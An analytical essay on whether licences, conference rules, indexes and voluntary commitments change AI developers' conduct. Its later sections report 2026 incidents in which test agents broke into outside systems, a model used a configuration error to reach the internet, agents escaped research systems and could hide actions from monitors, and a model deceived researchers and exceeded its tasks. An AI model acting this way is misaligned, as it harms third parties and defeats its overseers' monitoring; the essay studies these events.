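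LAION added labels after criticism of pornography, but it withdrew the whole dataset after child abuse images were discovered. The withdrawal changed the data itself and not just its documentation. The most obvious difference between the two cases is legal, because possessing images of child abuse is a serious crime in most countries and anyone who had downloaded them was at risk. The norm against such images is also extremely strong, and a single case isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the law.

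The cleaned dataset affects only models trained on it, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on the original version. Runway, which had published the model on Hugging Face, deleted its copy in August 2024 without giving a reason, but other users uploaded their own copies. The figure of 3 million downloads a month is from after that deletion.

Older datasets have persisted in the same way. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of pictures of people, built for research on face recognition or pedestrian tracking. The creators of two, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in 2019 after criticism that the people pictured had not consented. Researchers kept using both in new papers because copies still circulated and others had built new datasets from them. A scientist who downloads a derived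 dataset may never learn that its source was withdrawn.

Creators who withdraw a dataset can stop distributing the original, but they cannot recall existing copies on their own. Withdrawal is more effective as a signal that others should not use the dataset. A journal or conference could refuse papers that rely on it, which would reduce the reward for using it.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

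Developers can publish a model under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets anyone use and alter the model but forbids certain purposes, such as harassing people or exploiting children. Stable Diffusion's original licence was one of these, and it also required anyone who shared an altered version to pass on the same prohibitions.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al., 2024) estimated that about 40,000 model and software repositories had adopted licences with such clauses by the end of 2023. That is a large number for an idea that dates from 2018, but not all of these adoptions were independent decisions. Anyone who publishes a variant of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions, so one developer's choice can add thousands of repositories to the count.

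Many people who reuse models drop the conditions in their licences. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from datasets and models on Hugging Face to software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the cases where a model was used in an application, the application had a permissive licence that left out restrictive terms. These terms include bans on harmful use as well as other kinds of restriction. A programmer who leaves them out may be careless rather than malicious, but either way the next user is unlikely to know about them.

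Even if a licence's terms carry over to every copy of a model, someone has to enforce them. The owner has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit is worth the expense. This is rarely realistic when that person runs the model at home. Most of the celebrity models on Civitai were variants of models with some terms of use, but those terms did not prevent 15 million downloads.

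A licence has more force against a company that offers a model as a service. Stability AI changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai removed Stability AI's core models from its site's image generator the day before, as it announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai had a known address and a business to protect, and Stability AI could inspect the generator by visiting the page. Someone who had downloaded the models could keep using them in private.

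## Conference rules and developers' own accounts

Researchers who used the withdrawn face datasets could still publish their results. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, now forbids authors in its *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) from using a dataset that its creator has taken down, except to audit or criticise it. Authors who break the rule can lose their publication, and NeurIPS may inform their university or employer. This matters to researchers because publishing there carries prestige. In 2020 the organisers accepted about one in five of more than 9,400 papers.

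Since 2020, the organisers have mainly used this power to require authors to write about the harm their work might do. They have rarely used it to forbid anything.

### The statements of 2020

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers consider the likely harms of a piece of research. In 2020 NeurIPS adopted part of the idea by requiring every paper to include a section, exempt from the page limit, on the work's possible effects on society, "both positive and negative". The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement but might reject one on ethical grounds. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a group of ethics experts. Admitting a danger therefore brought an author no obvious benefit and might lead to an extra review.

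*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words. In 185 papers (10%), the statement was in effect an opt-out, such as "not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The organisers had told theorists that they could opt out, so it is mildly encouraging that three-quarters of them wrote something.

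The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the statement could not affect the training data. At most it could influence how the company released GPT-3 and what it built next.

It is hard to tell how many authors named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues found at least one synonym of "negative" in 80% of statements and at least one synonym of "positive" in 90%. They call this a crude proxy. An author can warn about surveillance without using any synonym of "negative", or use the word itself in a purely technical sense.

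Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes. One researcher did the sorting and discussed it regularly with the other two. These are some of the subjects they counted.

| Subject | Statements that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 (30%) |
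| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 (21%) |
| Privacy | 58 (19%) |
| The environment | 30 (10%) |
| Employment | 19 (6%) |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 18 (6%) |

The table mixes benefits with harms. Its privacy count includes one author who wrote that a method keeps personal data on the user's own device and another who wrote that a method could help companies target people by their activity. Efficiency, the most common subject, is mostly a technical virtue that authors listed as a benefit. The subjects that Nanayakkara and colleagues counted did not include weapons or hacking, which is unsurprising for 2020, when models were much weaker. Many authors warned in general terms, though, that malicious people might misuse their work, often in a brief caveat near the end.

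Some authors argued that they had only improved an existing method and so had not enabled any new kind of misuse. That may well be true of a single small improvement. But reviewers accept a method because it is better than the old one, and it may also be better for a malicious user. A dangerous model can result from hundreds of such improvements, and by this argument none of their authors would bear any responsibility for it.

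Neither study counted authors who had changed their work because of a possible harm. The closest figures count statements that gave advice. In 62 of the 300 statements (21%), authors recommended ways to use AI more safely or effectively, such as checking a model's assumptions or having a person review its output. In 72, they indicated who should act, naming companies, engineers, policymakers, other researchers and occasionally themselves. Most statements described finished work, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were well advanced. The 2020 statements are therefore a poor test of whether an earlier requirement could change a project. Stanford's ethics review is a better test because it takes place before researchers receive grant money.

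The rule probably changed what people wrote. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite research by Abeba Birhane and others, who found that influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society. Those papers are not strictly comparable to the ones written under the rule, but the contrast is large, and authors had little other reason to suddenly start writing sections on these effects.

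### From a statement to a checklist

The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who organised the 2021 conference, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The organisers replaced the statement with a list of questions that authors answer with "yes", "no" or "n/a". One was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The questions came with the paper template so that authors would see them earlier.

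Under the new rule, authors also had to fit any discussion of harm within the page limit. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine, but authors could spend the extra page on anything, so discussing misuse still left less room for results. To offset this, Beygelzimer and colleagues promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms. Reviewers may not do so, and Ashurst and colleagues had found that authors had few incentives to engage deeply with harms even under the old rule.

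NeurIPS is much stricter about requiring checklist answers than about their content. *FormCoach* (2025) still contains the checklist instructions, under which the organisers reject any paper without a checklist before review. An answer of "no" or "n/a" is generally not a reason for rejection. The easiest way to comply is therefore to fill in the form quickly without changing anything about the work.

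Other organisers have copied the idea. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. According to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing began encouraging statements about adverse impacts in 2024, on the grounds that people who study ethics can do harm too. The spread of this norm shows only what organisers expect authors to write.

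### The question about safeguards

The current checklist addresses dangerous models more directly. Authors must say whether they describe safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. In the accompanying guidance, NeurIPS says that people who release such a model should control its use, for example through usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. People who release images from the internet should explain how they excluded unsafe ones. The organisers acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult and ask only for a good-faith effort.

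Authors decide for themselves whether their work is risky enough for the question to apply. Three answers from 2026 illustrate the range of responses but are not a representative sample.

- In *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026), on a cheaper form of a calculation used in most language models, the authors answered "n/a" and wrote that the paper "has no such risk".
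- Dufault, Xu and Moses (2026), in *C3P*, trained a model on the stretches of DNA that control genes in bacteria. They also answered "n/a". To the separate question on social impact they answered "no", and explained that any effects would be remote and that their model does not generate anything.
- In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), on models that control robots, the authors answered "yes". They pointed out that the files they had released work only with other models, which users must obtain separately under licence.

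All three answers may be reasonable. Under the guidance that Dufault and colleagues reprint with their answers, authors need not mention that a general training method could help people make deepfakes faster. This spares readers much speculation, but it also writes into the rules the argument that a general improvement carries no responsibility. The "yes" is no stronger evidence of an effect on the work than the other answers, because it describes how the files already worked. The authors could have given it without adding any protection.

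A few rules have more force. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that facilitates illegal activity. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics experts, who can only comment on it. In extreme cases, the organisers may reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is. A developer of a dangerous model can usually avoid such rules by describing its main purpose as something else or by publishing elsewhere. The rules do not affect makers of celebrity deepfakes on Civitai, who do not need to publish at a conference.

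Conferences have influence over companies because company researchers co-write many of the accepted papers. In 2020, 39% of accepted papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. A few large employers could therefore affect how a sizeable part of the field answers the safeguards question, either by taking it seriously or by spreading a habit of answering in one line.

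### Checking the answers

Enforcing the checklist would require reviewers to agree on what counts as a good answer. Adam Wielinga's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that they would. Five people filled in the checklist for about 80 accepted papers from 2024, and all five did some of the same papers. They agreed less about subjective questions, such as broader impacts, than about technical ones. An AI model, given the same papers without the authors' answers, matched the human answer on broader impacts only about 65% of the time. It often answered "no" because it found no section with that heading, while people noticed remarks scattered through the text. The thesis doesn't test whether the authors' own answers were accurate, but if readers can't agree on whether a paper discusses its impact, the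 organisers would find it hard to punish an author for wrongly answering "yes".

In 2024 NeurIPS also offered authors an optional AI assistant that criticised their checklist answers before submission. In an example from *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), an author answers "yes" to whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects, on the grounds that there are no negative ones. The assistant advises identifying some anyway and asking other researchers what may have been overlooked. The advice is sensible, but an author can follow it just by adding a paragraph. NeurIPS concluded that the tool could help authors with scientific rigour but should probably not replace human reviewers.

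An experiment could show whether the questions affect models and datasets as well as papers. The organisers already run randomised experiments on peer review. They could send a random half of the papers that release a model or dataset to an ethics expert, and later compare what the two groups released. If more of the reviewed authors had filtered their data or restricted access, the review would have changed the releases in a way that matters to potential victims.

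NeurIPS also now requires anyone with an accepted paper to disclose outside funding from the previous three years, including donated computing, and financial ties that might seem to influence them. Researchers could use these disclosures to test whether company-funded AI papers reach conclusions that suit the company, as critics suspect company-funded energy research does.

### What researchers and engineers say about it

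Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, about the broader impact statement the conference required. Many were nonchalant about the statement or saw it as a burden. The great majority had spent less than two hours on it, and almost half had spent less than one. They were unsure how it would be judged and wanted examples to follow. But 16% had asked somebody else for help, and some supporters of the requirement said thinking about the question was the most valuable part. With only 50 respondents, the percentages are rough, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part.

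Engineers in companies face similar questions about data. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 people at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. After a first interview, each participant answered every question in a standard datasheet about a dataset they had recently worked with, then discussed the experience in a second interview. The questions covered consent, confidential information, the pay of data workers and the demographic groups in the data.

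The participants considered documentation useful, mainly because it helps colleagues find and understand a dataset, but it did not lead them to think about harm. They paid more attention to whether the company had approved a dataset for some purpose than to whether anyone should use it that way, and they did not connect the questions with responsible AI. When they couldn't answer a question, they typically didn't ask anyone. They may have focused on approval because their employer checks it. If so, a company could get employees to consider harm by making it part of the approval. The interviews can't confirm this, and Heger and colleagues warn against treating them as a test of datasheets, since participants received every question at once in a plain document and not as part of their normal work.

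Participants also wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible. This would save time, which is a large part of the burden. But the designers of datasheets deliberately left the answers to people, because they wanted answering the questions to make people think. Fully automating a datasheet might give a company better records but lead to less reflection. The company could instead automate facts such as file sizes and have a person answer the questions about harm.

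### What stops them, and how far to believe them

Lack of time and lack of reward are the best-supported obstacles. Survey respondents reported spending little time on their statements, which is consistent with the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues measured. Developers admit that disclosure is often a low priority, which is consistent with the sparse reports that companies publish about their models. Ashurst and colleagues also suggest that researchers may prefer to discuss minor risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's.

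Lack of authority is harder to judge, because the text of a statement doesn't show whether the researcher could have acted. A researcher who recommends that policymakers regulate deepfakes, or that engineers test a system before using it, may be passing on a problem that only those people can solve, or may be avoiding a decision within the researcher's own power, such as whether to publish the weights.

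Interviewers' questions can also change the answers they get. In Boyd's datasheet study, twice as many engineers had named an ethical problem by the end of the interview as had raised one unprompted, so a survey with direct questions would have overstated how attentive they were during the task. But people sometimes give unflattering answers about themselves. In the code of ethics experiment, many professionals said they would cheat an emissions test.

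Even honest respondents often can't say what they would have done without a rule. At Stanford, the share of researchers who said in a survey that the ethics review had influenced their design was much larger than the share who could name a concrete change in interviews.

Fear of losing one's job is probably the obstacle that interviews are worst at detecting. An engineer who is too afraid of a manager to object to a dangerous dataset has the same reason to keep quiet with an interviewer, especially one the company has let in. If such interviews turn up few complaints about retaliation, that is therefore only weak evidence that employees feel free to object. Anonymous surveys reduce the problem, but they make it harder to check an answer against what the respondent's team went on to build.

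## Frontier companies' promises and conduct

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have made many public promises about safety. Most are voluntary commitments that no law compels them to keep. Outsiders can compare a dated promise with what the company did afterwards, without relying on what its engineers dare to tell interviewers. The company's motives are harder to establish. For example, it may stop training after a security failure because of an old promise, fear of a lawsuit, pressure from staff, concern about sales, or several of these together.

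### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government attached no penalties and set up no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether the companies kept their commitments.

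They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to a model's weights only to staff who need it. For each company and question, two researchers independently looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company's score is its percentage of "yes" answers.

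The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13.3%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
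| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for marking AI-made content is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still better than the result for any other commitment. The two figures for protecting weights differ because Palantir's score is inconsistent. Palantir is among eleven companies with a score of zero in the text, which gives an average of 17%, but it has full marks in the tables, which raises the average to 23%.

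All these scores measure public disclosure more than conduct. A "no" means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence from the company, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company that guards its weights well may score zero because it keeps the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Full marks can also go to a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks, journalism and outside tests, so each company largely controlled its own result. They also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

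All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the capability reporting to market forces.

The audit can't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never led the field could argue that it had promised nothing about its actual products. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, in which they could explain what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway.

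### Indexes of transparency and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an index that scores developers of foundation models, or large general-purpose models, on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition introduced new questions and covered several companies for the first time. Scores also depend on effort. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably better, and one developer, AI21 Labs, rose from 25 to 66 in two years.

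Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers infer that these companies share an incentive to avoid a low score but have little incentive to stand out with a high one. A norm that people enforce only by criticising the worst offenders would produce this pattern. The companies might also score alike because they receive similar legal advice about what they can safely disclose.

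The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from before 4 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The best safety grade has barely changed. In 2024 Anthropic got the highest, a C, while the other five companies got D+ or lower and Meta failed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. In December 2025 OpenAI had improved enough to share the top grade of C+ with Anthropic, according to a report reprinted on Magzter. Meta had risen to fourth place by 2026. The best companies are also better at sharing safety information than at preparing for the gravest risks. The highest grade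 in 2026 was a B+ for information sharing, but no company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people.

Each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a grade changed because the company did or because the panel did. Two of the seven experts founded campaigning organisations, which may make them stricter than other experts would be. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. But experts can mark a company down for abandoning a promise, which wasn't possible in the White House audit.

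### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made an unusually measurable promise in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

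The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it anything close to a fifth.

OpenAI probably did not keep the promise as most people understood it. Outsiders can't be certain, because the company hasn't published the necessary figures and could count other teams' safety work towards the total. Commercial interest is a plausible cause, since chips used for safety experiments can't be used to train the next product or serve customers. The promise was also easy to neglect because OpenAI had not committed to reporting how much computing power the team received.

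### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's researchers cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment, as a reason to test data filtering. In the original policy, which went further than most, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

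Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Models of competition partly support this, because in them restraint by one company achieves less than a rule for all. However, a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close behind. An exception for close rivals therefore removes many of the cases where the promise would have made a difference.

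Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. A defender of Anthropic could reply that openly withdrawing a promise is better than leaving it in place and breaking it under pressure.

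Competition is the most likely cause, since it appears in the new condition and would explain why four companies moved in the same direction. A California law may also have contributed. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes an unconditional promise riskier for the company. The timing fits this explanation but also fits others.

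Anthropic has promised less about how it will respond to danger from its models, but in return it discloses more about that danger. It now publishes Risk Reports, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Promises about military use weakened in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications, but gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. The prospect of government contracts is an obvious reason, though some executives may also have changed their minds about national defence.

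### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking skill in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks.

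According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

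These measures are much better evidence of changed conduct than a published framework, because they affected training and cost money. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. (The 2023 promise was for research, whereas this computing power is for monitoring models.) Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also said it had begun to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training its most capable models, which would change the models themselves. But nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own account.

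OpenAI first stopped running models before it had reached its conclusion about Astra, so the break-in best explains that step. The conclusion about Astra then led OpenAI to monitor every use of the model with tools and to require its strictest security for work on it. The Preparedness Framework may therefore have had some effect of its own, by setting in advance a level at which the company would treat a model differently. Fear of lawsuits and of losing customers would also have favoured caution, since few businesses want an agent that attacks other companies.

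Competition limited how long OpenAI was willing to wait. On the day of the announcement, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its own models during tests. At the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted outside evaluations of hacking skill and paused some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so a formal promise was evidently not necessary for a short, partial pause. A complete stop while rivals continued would put a company at a much greater disadvantage, and neither company has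 tried one.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

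Outsiders largely have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its products' safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

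Each of these pauses followed an incident, and the developer decided for itself when to resume. The incidents gave companies a reason to improve security, which years of general warnings had not done. But outside organisations had to suffer the intrusions first. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The model that OpenAI held back

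OpenAI had planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but news came out at the end of September that the company had shelved it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

The same faults that raised safety concerns would have made the model a worse product, so this is a less clear case of a company giving up revenue for safety than it looks. OpenAI said that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. A business that lets an agent into its accounts cares about both. OpenAI also gave up less than a developer with nothing else to sell would have, because customers could keep using the original GPT-6 Astra, which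 had come out only weeks earlier.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market debut until 2027, while Anthropic was days away from its own listing. Investors could have pushed OpenAI towards either caution or speed. Another serious incident might have frightened them, but so might a long wait for a new model while a rival attracted attention.

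The decision delayed the improved model by weeks and probably kept a less reliable version from the public. To find out whether OpenAI also built the successor differently, outsiders would need both versions' results on the same tests of whether a model stays within its instructions. Comparing GPT-6.1 with models OpenAI released before the summer would also help. If those earlier models had similar faults, the incidents had raised the company's standards.

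### Pledges to let evaluators in

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models and pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Staff pressure may have contributed. Amodei's essay came after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of threats to humanity's existence, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Industry employees have also raised concerns in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Companies compete hard for researchers, so a resignation can hurt a company more than a critical article. But the summer's incidents had alarmed staff, customers and politicians, so any one group's effect is hard to isolate.

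In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and other specialists soon set out what a credible arrangement would require. They wrote that evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let evaluators publicly describe the access they had.

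Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October, with METR. OpenAI announced four on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms with Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's with OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague in the same field, except on a few subjects | Substantive talks only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is involved |
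| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Complaints about removals | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The details on Anthropic come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The excluded subjects are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The METR team also has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

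Anthropic therefore appears to have largely kept its pledge, at least with one organisation. OpenAI has kept only part of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

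Goodfire's role fits the researchers' minimum conditions least well. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work, but he welcomes the programme as a whole and considers all four organisations good choices.

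Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC.

It is too early to tell whether the evaluators will change any model. Apollo's four months will end around March 2027. Its agreed tasks at least concern development itself, since it will examine whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developer. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A delayed release or an altered training run after an unfavourable finding would be a useful sign of an effect, especially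 if the company had not already found the problem itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to adopt internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have their boards oversee the work, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

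The accord originally left much unsettled, but by December it had deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the controls should stop models from using digital systems in unexpected ways, a problem close to what had gone wrong that summer.

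These terms fix some faults in the 2023 commitments. A deadline makes a broken promise easier to recognise, and an auditor can see more than a researcher who reads company websites. But the companies still face no legal penalty if they miss a deadline. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges that the accord contains a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so it might gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

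The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of Altman's earlier promise, by giving it a weaker, shared one to cite instead. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it presented them as supporting its commitments under the accord, which asks for independent assessment but not employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise, and thinks OpenAI seems to be retreating from it. However, the accord also commits Meta, Nvidia and xAI to outside auditors, and some of them might otherwise have done nothing.

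Political pressure and the companies' wish to avoid stricter rules probably explain much of the accord. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and has shown little interest in imposing rules, according to CNBC. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That possibility gives companies a reason to keep their promises for now, but the reason will weaken if they stop believing the accord could become binding.

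### What binding rules add

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did. It can't do this to a law, which also binds its competitors, but the law's effect depends on what it requires and whether anybody enforces it.

California's law requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters if fear keeps them from speaking to evaluators. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, the companies write their own frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by keeping their promises vague.

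Another problem is that a company reporting on itself can leave out whatever it prefers not to reveal. Illinois has a law on audits that could help, because an auditor may notice what is missing. How well this works depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor.

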